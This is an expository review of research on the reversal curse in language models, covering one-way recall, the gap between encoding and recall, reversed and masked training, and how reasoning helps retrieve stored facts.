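Without the identity sentences, a reverse link makes the matrix more complex. With them, raising the reverse link from 0 to 1 lowers the norm from 2.24 to 2, because a matrix of four ones repeats a single pattern. With the link at 1, the cue "Bob" supports "Alice" and "Bob" equally, so the model relies on the word "wife" to choose Alice.

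This effect requires a matrix made from two sets of weights. In our four-name model, each score can change on its own, and training on "Pfeiffer, Pfeiffer" would lower Cruise's score along with Dante's and Florence's.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with 100 couples made by randomly pairing real first names. With the method, the model answered almost 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with none after training on forward sentences alone. Results were similar for parents and children. Ma and colleagues give a success rate of 40% in the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

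The model never learned to answer reverse questions from plain sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice". When asked for Bob's wife, it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time. The version that worked used the question "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice", and repeated each forward fact six times.

The two kinds of identity sentence are equivalent in the theory but quite different for a language model. "The wife of Alice's husband" trains the model to apply the reverse relation to a description of Bob, and another training sentence says that the name of Alice's husband is Bob. No training example puts Bob's name before Alice's, so the model had to combine separate examples, but it had much more help than it would get from sentences that only link a name to itself.

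The method was also fragile:

- Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a number that took up one token, but about 10% for names of three tokens, such as "Catalina".
- Weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, also mattered. Accuracy was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

These results show that next-token training can produce reverse recall even if the text doesn't state the fact in reverse. But ordinary text contains few sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", so the results give little reason to expect reverse recall from normal training.

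### Predicting the same text in a different order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem in terms of probability instead of weights. The probability of two tokens appearing together can be calculated in either order:

*p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) × *p*(*b* given *a*) = *p*(*b*) × *p*(*a* given *b*).

The two products are equal for any consistent set of probabilities. But next-token training on "*a*, *b*" adjusts only the first, and does not ensure that the network's other predictions agree with it. Kitouni and colleagues call this failure the factorization curse. Three tokens can be predicted in six orders and four tokens in 24, but next-token training uses only one.

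The four-name model already has this inconsistency after one training step. It gives Pfeiffer a probability of 48% after Cruise and 25% after any other name. If all four cues are equally common, Bayes' rule gives Cruise a 39% chance of being the name before Pfeiffer. But when Pfeiffer is the cue, the model gives Cruise only 25%. The weights contain enough information to favour Cruise, but using it would require trying every name as a cue and comparing the results.

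Training on reversed text does not fix one-way recall when names span several tokens. Reversing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" token by token gives "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", but a reverse question needs the names to swap places while the tokens within each name stay in order. In an artificial test with two-token keys and values, models trained on normal text answered 100% of forward questions correctly and none of the reverse questions. Adding token-reversed text to the training data didn't change either score.

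Kitouni and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, on Wikipedia passages. It then answered 21% of forward questions correctly and 5.2% of reverse ones. The reverse score was about the same at the start of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have hardly improved reverse recall. The researchers suggest that the model's earlier training text stated some of the facts in the other order.

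The same problem affects database-style questions. If a model learns about footballers from text that always gives the name before the nationality and position, it may describe a named player correctly but invent names when asked to list players of a given nationality.

### A short code doesn't require reverse recall

Under a left-to-right model, the code for "*a*, *b*" has a length of

−log₂ *p*(*a*) − log₂ *p*(*b* given *a*).

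When *a* comes before *b* in the training text, the next-token loss does not include the probability of *a* given *b*, so two models can compress the text equally well even if one of them always fails to recall *a* from *b*.

Suppose there are a million equally likely names. Naming one takes about 20 bits, so a pair takes about 40 if the model hasn't learned the link between them. A forward link reduces that to about 20. This saves all 20 bits of mutual information between the names, so a reverse link would save nothing more on a text that always gives them in the same order.

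If training text contains only "A is B", a separate reverse link would waste a model's limited space. In the formula from Pan and colleagues, the link's frequency would be zero, and so would the best number of bits to allocate to it. A model could therefore compress the text perfectly and still fail the reverse question. We can't infer from a low loss on such text that the weights let the model recall the fact from either A or B.

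### Why a better learner might still reverse facts

Real text collections state facts in both orders. The reversed statement "B is A" should appear in them more often than a statement that pairs a name with a description from a different fact. Berglund and colleagues therefore expect a good learner to raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B". By that standard, the reversal curse is also a failure of compression, because the model does not learn a real regularity in its training text.

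This is a good objection to treating one-way recall as optimal on web text, but its force depends on how much a model would gain by learning the regularity. Berglund and colleagues note that both orders often appear in the same document. In their example, one sentence identifies Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space, and the next begins "As the first woman in space" before naming her again. As with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a model can copy the second mention from the first, so storing a two-way link in its weights would improve its predictions little. The link helps more when a fact appears in one order in one document and in the other order in another.

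By the end of training, a model that has seen two documents stating a fact in opposite orders may have stored a separate link for each order. Earlier in training, a model that could reverse facts would predict the second document better when first reaching it. Adding up the code length of each document, measured just before the model trains on it, would reward that ability. But an ordinary training step reduces the loss on the current text, regardless of how the change affects predictions for later text.

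A useful rule would also have to be selective about which statements it reverses. Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss function that treated both directions alike could turn "John is tall" into "tall is John". Similarly, "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on text with the entities swapped. When no marker showed the swap, the model drew this kind of false inference 44% of the time, but it made no such errors when there was a marker.

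A larger collection of text does not guarantee that a model will see each fact in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute the fact that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens to Zipf's law. Under this law, many facts appear only a few times, even in a very large collection.

A reversal rule could shorten the code only by a limited amount. If a fact appears only once, there is no second statement for the rule to help predict. If it appears thousands of times, the text probably contains both orders, and the model can learn each directly. The rule would help most with facts that appear a few times, in different documents and in both orders. Each of those facts contributes little to the total loss, so training only weakly favors learning the rule for them.

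## Is an unanswered fact absent from the weights or only hard to reach?

A model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have no record of him, or it may have a record that the question doesn't bring out. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by testing each fact both with and without the passage it came from.

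### Testing a fact with and without its passage

The researchers took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One paragraph describes Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again started with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the paragraph up to the word "bassist" and asked it to continue. In another version of the test, they gave it the same text and asked for the bassist's name. They then removed the paragraph and asked a short forward question (who was the bassist?) and a short reverse question (which band did Paterson and the three others form?), each in two wordings.

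Each model answered every question eight times. For each question *q*, *g*(*q*) is the share of right answers among those an automatic grader marked as right or wrong. A model has encoded a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two versions with the passage. It knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage. In the encoding test, models had to answer without reasoning (writing intermediate text before the answer) so that they couldn't work out the fact from other facts. For the other questions, the researchers tested the models with and without reasoning.

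The table covers six of the 13 models, all from 2025. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of encoded facts that each model recalled without reasoning.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning | Recalled, as a share of encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% | 65% |
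| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 6% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall now limits the strongest models more than storage does. These models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99.

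Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact after one success out of two, but as knowing it only after four out of four. GPT-5 answered both forward questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions, including the reversed ones, for only 65%. So in about half of its recall failures, it could answer the forward questions and failed only in reverse.

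The encoding test runs in only one direction. The researchers made no reverse version because the passage often contains the answer, which is frequently the article's title. A high encoding score therefore means that a model can produce what came next in a passage when given the text before it. This is good evidence that the weights hold the information, because the researchers tried to leave out facts that a model could guess from the passage. But a model could pass the test equally well whether it stored the link between two facts in one direction or both.

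In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encoded more facts and recalled a larger share of those they had encoded. As size increased, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, and recall rose from 6% to 47% of encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues also argue that larger models store more without necessarily getting better at recall. Recall failures did become more common with size, but the smallest model had encoded so little that it had few facts to fail to recall.

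### Rare facts that a model has encoded

Calderon and colleagues studied rare facts by comparing articles in the top and bottom fifths by page views. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular articles and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular articles but only 63.3% from unpopular ones, a gap of about 21 points.

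For unpopular articles, the model encoded and recalled about 60% of the facts, encoded but did not recall 35%, and did not encode 5%. Most of its failures were therefore on facts it had encoded, so a wrong answer about a rare fact doesn't necessarily mean the model had no room for it.

The 21-point gap isn't due only to rarity, though, because a fact counts as recalled only if the model also passes the reverse questions. Those questions may lower recall most for unpopular articles, since few documents state a rare fact in reverse order.

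A model may complete a passage but fail the forward question because the passage supplies more cues. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, and the question alone leaves odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the right one. It would then answer correctly 20% of the time and fail the test. If the passage contains three further cues that each double the odds, they rise to 2 to 1, and the model answers correctly 67% of the time. In this example, the link is in the weights but is too weak to usually produce the right answer without the extra cues. Calderon and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that models did about as well with everyday wording as with wording close to the source, with no significant difference across 104 comparisons.

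If this is right, the difference between "absent" and "hard to reach" is partly a matter of degree. A short question is enough to retrieve a fact with a strong link, while a fact with a weak link takes the whole passage. If the link is weaker still, even the passage isn't enough.

### Obscure facts outside the test

The choice of facts may explain why Calderon and colleagues found near-complete encoding, while even the strongest models missed most questions in the hardest tier of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could measure encoding in small models too. They chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to prioritize it in training, and they acknowledge that its facts are relatively prominent. Even facts from a little-read Wikipedia article may therefore get higher priority in training than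 facts found only in a local newspaper or an old staff directory.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also tests models differently, using short questions without the original passage, so some of the facts that models missed may be encoded in Calderon and colleagues' sense. To find out how many, researchers would have to give models the passages that state those facts, cut off just before the answer.

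The result might not be over 95% again. Gemma 3 4B had encoded only 43% of the Wikipedia facts, as we would expect if small models lack the space for them. A much larger model could likewise have encoded only some of a set of much rarer facts. The two studies are compatible if the strongest models have encoded nearly all prominent facts, including many that they can't recall, but still lack many obscure ones.

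### Recognising an answer and producing one

Reverse questions were harder than forward ones for 12 of the 13 models, including GPT-5, whose recall rate was about 9 points lower on them. When Calderon and colleagues made the same questions multiple-choice, with four options, nine models did better on the reverse versions and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers argue that a model without a two-way association should do poorly on reverse questions in any format. They conclude that models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it.

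That conclusion doesn't follow, because a multiple-choice question puts the missing name in the prompt. One reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model with only a forward link from Love and Money to Paterson can answer by checking which option leads to him.

Calderon and colleagues did not test for this kind of forward check, but an earlier experiment gives good evidence for it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the name-first and description-first groups of Berglund and colleagues' invented people. They then asked the models open and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the models.

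| Question | Name first in training | Description first in training |
|---|---|---|
| Open, from name to description | 92–97% | 5–11% |
| Open, from description to name | 0–4% | 85–94% |
| Four options, from name to description | 65–75% | 24–28% |
| Four options, from description to name | 65–78% | 22–31% |

The scores for open questions measure how many words of the right answer appear in the response, so a few points may come from common words. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

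The scores in the last row are the most informative. When the name came first in training, models could pick it out from four options even though they could almost never produce it, which matches Calderon and colleagues' result. But when the description came first, they did no better than guessing among the options, even though they could produce the same names without any. If the models had stored each fact as a two-way record, they should have chosen correctly in both cases. Their success depended on whether training had given them a link from the name to the description.

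Lin and colleagues found more direct signs that the models started from the names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The fact began with a name in at least 70% of cases, and usually in over 90%. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. When asked to pick the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work and chose him. It apparently started from Pendleton's name and attached the question's description to it. Multiple-choice scores stayed near chance even after training on the description-first sentences for 20 passes instead of 3.

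Lin and colleagues nevertheless take the success on reverse multiple-choice questions as evidence that models can generalise from "A is B" to "B is A" when both are in the prompt. To the objection that a model might simply choose the name that appeared alongside the description in training, they reply that this would also have worked for the description-first group, where the models failed. The reply is good, but it counts equally against the idea that models store a fact in a form they can use in both directions. The results for both groups can be explained if the model starts from the name and checks forward to the description. This is an inference from the two papers, and neither draws it.

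Lin and colleagues tested mostly small models on facts about people, and did not show that the strongest proprietary models also start from names. GPT-5 may well have links in both directions for many Wikipedia facts, especially if its training text stated them in both orders. But we can't tell from its multiple-choice scores, because a model with one-way links could get the same scores.

Multiple choice also requires less information than producing a name, whichever direction the question runs. In the earlier example based on Guo and Li's theory, a 10-bit code for the right name also matched nearly 1,000 wrong names out of a million. The same code would single out the right answer from four options 99.7% of the time. A model can therefore store too little information to produce a name but enough to recognise it.

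One way to keep the options from acting as cues is to leave them out of the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on name-first sentences from the same dataset. They then prompted it with only a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones. The model was almost never right.

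The near-zero score is far below the 65% to 78% that Lin and colleagues' models scored when they could see the names, but it is also well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model always preferred names that had followed descriptions in its training sentences, whatever the description said. That preference could have masked a weak link to the right name, so the experiment is better evidence that hidden options don't help than that no reverse link exists.

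### The reverse answer inside the forward links

As in the four-name model, forward links can contain the answer to a reverse question without making it easy to reach. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names, and one of them belongs to the director of "A Journey Through Time". Given the right name, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to that description. Given any of the other 999 names, it assigns the description a probability of 0.0001. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right name given the description is

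0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.90.

The forward links therefore identify the director with about 90% confidence. But this requires 1,000 forward checks, one for each name, and ordinary next-token prediction doesn't do them.

The number of candidates makes a large difference:

| Possible names | Forward checks needed | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.9997 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
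| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.009 |

Checking four names, as in a multiple-choice question, makes the answer nearly certain. When there are a million names to check, the small probabilities for the wrong names add up to more than the probability for the right one. To identify the director among that many, forward links would have to be much more selective, giving each wrong name a probability closer to one in ten million.

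In this sense, Calderon and colleagues are right that a failed reverse question needn't mean the information is missing. But information that takes 1,000 checks to extract is not an association the model can use in both directions, which is what the relational reading requires.

### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning before answering could make such checks possible, because the model can write down a candidate and then use it as a cue. The gains from reasoning were largest where direct recall was weakest. With reasoning, GPT-5's recall rate rose by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by 20 points on facts from unpopular articles and 11 on facts from popular ones, which cut the gap between those from about 21 points to 12.5.

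Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models reach facts they have already stored. It could also help them work out answers from other facts, which a model may lack too if it hasn't encoded the answer. The researchers think this is less likely because their questions don't require several steps.

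Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether reasoning reaches answers that a model would not otherwise produce. They used three models that can answer with or without reasoning, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. The advantage of reasoning persisted and often widened as the number of attempts grew. If reasoning only raised the probability of answers that were already fairly likely, its advantage should have shrunk, because the model without reasoning would eventually produce those answers too. On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once in a large number of attempts.

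Gekhman and colleagues describe the additional answers as effectively unreachable without reasoning. That is fair for practical purposes, but the model could still hold a weak link to them. An answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each attempt would usually not appear in 100 attempts.

One reason for the gains is that a longer text gives the model more steps of computation before it has to answer, even if the words contain no information. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the phrase only once helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, performance declined once the filler grew beyond about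 2,000 tokens.

The content of the reasoning helps as well, especially over many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length.

Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed all ten kings in order. It also named the tenth correctly when given only the facts about the first nine, but when given meaningless text in place of those facts, it named the seventh. One-way links would explain this, since reciting a list from the start uses each name as a cue for the next. But a two-way record could produce the same result, and the experiment didn't separately test reverse questions.

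Gekhman and colleagues also report that the model's reasoning often listed candidate answers. On a reverse question, the model could then check each candidate by recalling the fact in the forward direction. That would explain why GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions nearly closed, but nobody has yet measured how much of the gain comes from such checks. The explanation also requires the model to think of the right candidate.

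Reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were correct, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among attempts at the same question, those with false facts were still right less often, but the difference was smaller.

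Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps them remember. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The models don't need the instruction for mathematics and coding, but they did better on these questions with it. Ma and Hewitt also report that reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning leading to correct answers improved recall. So a model's score with reasoning is not an upper limit on what its weights contain either.

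### Putting the fact back in the prompt

A model can fail a reverse question even when it is able to reverse facts. Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a single statement in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues later made the task harder by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash a large set of training documents at once, so that it also had to find the relevant statement. Its accuracy on reverse questions about the invented people was close to 100%, compared with nearly zero after fine-tuning on the same facts.

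The experiment shows that the model can reverse a fact when the prompt states it. The difficulty is getting from the question to that statement. Because the prompt supplies the fact, the experiment doesn't test whether the weights contain it.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, studied that step in small models trained from scratch. They created 1,000 entities and trained a model on 20,000 forward statements and the reversals of 19,800 of them. The model scored close to zero on the 200 reversals they held back. The researchers then trained a model with "oracle retrieval", which puts a relevant training document in the prompt along with some irrelevant ones. This model did very well on the same 200 reversals.

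The successful version of retrieval also relied on training documents that stated a fact in both orders, one after the other. When the researchers removed these documents, accuracy on the held-back reversals fell to about 12%, even with the relevant document in the prompt. The model apparently needed practice at reversing statements within a document before it could use a retrieved document to answer a reversed question.

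In another experiment, the model learned codebooks, each assigning codes to 40 symbols. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the encoding exercises. The model could recite the full definition when given the codebook's name, but it could encode these symbols only if the definition was in the prompt. The information was in the weights and the model could recall it, but did not use it for a task that training had never linked it to.

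Reasoning could in principle solve the codebook problem because the question names the codebook, so the model could recite the definition and then use it. A reverse question is harder. To answer "Who taught Aristotle?" from the statement "Plato taught Aristotle", a model with one-way links would have to start from Plato, the missing answer. Oracle retrieval avoids this difficulty because the researchers, who know the answer, choose the document.

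A model without that help needs another route, such as recalling that Aristotle studied at the Academy and that the Academy's founder was Plato. *Latent learning* offers some evidence that models use such connections. When related facts in a dataset gave strong hints, even models without retrieval did fairly well on held-out reversals, and their scores fell when Lampinen and colleagues weakened the hints. Famous people appear in many related facts, so a model has many possible routes to them. Someone like Mary Lee Pfeiffer, who appears in few, is harder to connect to her son unless the training text also names her before him.

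## When a model learns both directions, does it store the fact once or twice?

GPT-5 can answer many reverse questions. It might store each fact as one record that it can use in both directions, as the relational reading predicts, or as two one-way links. Both can produce the same answers, so the answers alone don't show which it uses, but the two should take up different amounts of space.

### What a second table costs

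Suppose a million names each belong to one of a million descriptions. The first name could go with any of the million descriptions, the second with any of the remaining 999,999, and so on. Picking out the right arrangement takes

log₂(1,000,000!) ≈ 18.5 million bits,

or about 18.5 bits per pair. A table that lists the description for every name holds all of this information. A second table, which lists the name for every description, adds none, because anyone could produce it by re-sorting the first. Two separate tables nevertheless take 37 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, one table needs about 9.2 million parameters and two need 18.5 million.

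The second table makes reverse questions faster to answer. With only the first, a reverse question could require up to a million forward checks, which ordinary next-token prediction doesn't do. Storing the fact twice may be the most efficient way to answer reverse questions directly, unless the network can use one record in both directions.

Such a record is possible in principle. In the associative memory described earlier, the matrix *W* = *ab*ᵀ linked Cruise's vector *a* to Pfeiffer's vector *b*, with a score of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives its transpose, *W*ᵀ = *ba*ᵀ, and the reverse score becomes *b*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*a* = 1. One matrix is therefore enough if some part of the network can use it in both directions. Otherwise, the reverse link needs its own entry.

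The most direct test would be to fill models of a fixed size with pairs and count how many they hold. A model trained on both directions should hold nearly as many pairs as a model trained on one if the two directions share a record, and about half as many if they don't. The experiments below measured recall and internal states instead, so their evidence on storage is less direct.

### Training on reversed text

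The simplest remedy for the reversal curse is to train the model on both orders. Golovneva and colleagues train a model on every text twice, once as written and once reversed. Reversing text token by token scrambles names, so their more successful versions either keep each name intact or cut the text into random segments and reverse the order of the segments. In one example, a sentence that begins "Cruise was born" and ends "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes one that begins "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends "on born was Cruise". The model still predicts from left to right, and learns reversed English much as it would learn a second language.

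This works well on invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, on sentences that put an invented person's name before the description. When asked to name the person from the description, the model's accuracy rose from zero to 89.7% with intact names and to 99.0% with random segments. When training put the description first and the question gave the name and asked for the description, only random segments helped much, raising accuracy from 4% to 70%.

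The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of normal text, and others on one trillion tokens in both normal and reversed order. Given a celebrity's parent, the normal model named the celebrity 0.9% of the time on one attempt and 3.9% within ten. The best reverse-trained model did so 3.6% and 10.4% of the time. To save computation, the researchers kept names intact in only 5% of that model's reversed text, so keeping them intact in more of it might improve the results.

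A model trained on reversed text can learn it as a separate set of links, without connecting the two directions. Results on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies suggest that this happens. When the reversal kept names intact, the model recovered 99.0% of full names from questions that gave all six attributes, but 0.0% from questions that gave only a birth date, even though training had included questions of this kind about half the people.

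Shared birth dates can't explain the score of zero. With 100,000 people spread evenly over 67,200 possible dates, guessing among the people born on a given date would be right about half the time. The model could still give a person's birth date when given their name, so if it had stored birth dates in a form that worked in both directions, it should have scored near 50%.

Golovneva and colleagues attribute the zero to the reversed biographies putting the name after all the attributes. The model learns to predict the name from the attributes together, so one attribute isn't enough. The same model scored only 0.3% when asked for the surname alone, because it had learned to write the first name first. Both failures suggest that the model learned a second set of links with its own cues, rather than using the original links in reverse.

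### Filling in hidden words

Masked training hides some of the tokens in a text and has the model restore them. This also gives the model practice at predicting A from B, even if the text never puts B first. A masked diffusion model is trained with a randomly chosen share of the tokens hidden, anywhere from none to all. It generates text by starting with every position hidden and filling the positions in. Kitouni and colleagues found that training a model to predict tokens in many orders greatly reduces the reversal curse, but that just letting it look at text on both sides does not do so reliably.

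There is a gap in the usual explanation of why masking helps. The training example has a hidden word to the left of B, as in "\_\_ is B", while the reverse question has one to the right, as in "B is \_\_". Jeon and colleagues analyse why practice on one helps with the other. In their one-layer model, the presence of B adds

α × *Y*(A, B)

to the score for answering A. *Y*(A, B) is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is the attention that the hidden position pays to B. Word order affects α but leaves *Y*(A, B) alone. Restoring A in the trained order strengthens *Y*(A, B) and weakens the links from B to every other answer, and the reverse question then draws on the same link.

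Their experiments with one-layer models support this. Each training sequence contained a lowercase letter with its capital somewhere after it, and the researchers tested whether the model could restore the lowercase letter when the capital came first. The result depended on how the model represented position. In sequences of ten tokens, accuracy was 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance-based amount to the attention score. Accuracy was 43.1% with RoPE, the most common scheme in current models, which can change attention more when the order changes, and 11.5% with learned position vectors that alter the stored link itself. All three models scored over 98% in the trained order.

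This amounts to storing a link once for two *word orders*, not storing a fact once for two directions. In both of Jeon and colleagues' tests, the model is given B and has to supply A. Supplying B when given A uses *Y*(B, A), a separate entry in the same matrix, which is strengthened when B is hidden during training. The theory therefore attributes good reverse recall to two links per fact.

Large diffusion models still do worse in reverse. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions. The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.7% and "Whose parent is B?" only 24.9%.

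Wording explains part of this gap. "Whose child is A?" asks for the parent, just as the training questions did, yet the model answered it correctly only 24.5% of the time. The proposed remedy hides whole names at once, adds reversed statements for 200 of the pairs and trains the model to name the inverse relation. It raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" to only 49.8%. Because the results are so sensitive to wording, we can't tell how much of the 46.7% depends on a link the model also uses in the forward direction.

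### Looking for a single record

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested more directly whether a model that answers reverse questions correctly stores one record of a fact or two. They used masked training on BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters, and masked fine-tuning on Gemma 3 4B, which predicts from left to right. In masked fine-tuning, the model is given a sentence with some words hidden and then predicts the full sentence. They also trained small models from scratch on three-token facts. In every case, the test facts appeared in training only in the forward order.

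| Test facts | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, with A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to zero on all of these. The last column shows the effect of masking. When the researchers stopped hiding the first entity, the models still saw both entities together in every sentence and learned to predict the second, but they never had to predict the first from the second, and reverse recall disappeared.

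The opposite experiment gave the same result. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model that sometimes had to restore A or the relation but never B. The model then scored 0% on a *forward* question, with A given and B hidden. It had used B as a cue throughout training but couldn't produce it. Each direction seems to need its own training, as we would expect if each has its own link.

Another possible reason for these zeros is that a model that never has to produce a name may not learn to output it, whatever it has stored about the person. Coda-Forno and colleagues describe such a bias against tokens that are never prediction targets. This explanation works less well for masked fine-tuning, where the model had to write A in the full sentence. It could copy A from the incomplete version just before it, so it practised producing the name without learning to infer it from B.

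The researchers also checked whether masking had only taught the models to associate two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they asked what glon are more dangerous than. A model that had only associated the two names would have answered "femp". The models never did, so whatever they stored included the direction of the relation.

Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activity in each model's feed-forward layers at the point where it had to answer. They used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, to compare the states for forward and reverse questions about the same fact. The two states were far apart. In the masked model, a fact's reverse was about as distant as an unrelated fact.

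Two distant states could still have a regular relationship, for example if reversing a fact always moved the state in a similar direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the state for each reverse question from the state for its forward question, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from differences between separate facts. For masked fine-tuning, the classifier did no better than chance when the two separate facts were unrelated. For the masked model, it failed mainly when they had the same first entity. They conclude that their results are consistent with two entries per fact.

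The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The models are small, the distances are averages over only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated relationship between the two states. The paper's results also conflict on which method groups facts more strongly by their first entity. The distance measurements suggest it is masked fine-tuning, but the classifier results suggest it is masked training.

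A more basic problem is that the measurements compare internal states, not weights. One question requires the model to produce A and the other requires B, so the states just before the answer should differ even if both answers come from the same weights. For example, a network that used *W* for one question and *W*ᵀ for the other would store the fact once but have two different states. The measurements are good evidence against a single internal state that represents the whole fact, but only weak evidence that the fact takes up twice the space in the weights.

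Storing the two directions in separate places in the weights doesn't necessarily take twice the bits either. In the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, forward and reverse links occupy different blocks of a matrix, but identity sentences favour a solution in which both blocks repeat one pattern. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that masked training produces the right behaviour, and call the question of separate memories "an implementation debate". The implementation still matters for compression, because it determines how many bits the fact takes.

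### Reverse recall without practice in reverse

Reverse recall is better evidence of a shared record when the model was never trained to predict A from B, because learning the forward fact must then have changed weights that the reverse question also uses. Two groups have achieved such recall in small models trained from scratch.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models of 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families of ten people. Each family had 36 facts about who was whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For half the families, the researchers left out every "father" and "mother" fact, so the models had to work these out from the remaining facts, such as whose son someone was.

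All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but their accuracy on the missing ones varied greatly, depending on weight decay and chance. Below a weight decay of 1.0, every model did badly. Above it, some models still failed while others were almost always right, even when only the random seed differed.

Kim and colleagues then compared a model that had succeeded with one that had failed. They took the vectors for two people, *s* and *o*, from the middle of the network and looked for a matrix *M* for each relation such that

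*s*ᵀ*Mo*

is close to 1 when the relation holds and close to 0 when it doesn't. This is a bilinear structure. In the successful model, such matrices picked out the right person more than 95% of the time in the best layers, compared with 33% for guessing among the plausible family members. In the failed model, they stayed near the level of guessing. Two simpler structures, in which a relation adds a fixed vector or applies a fixed linear map, explained neither model well.

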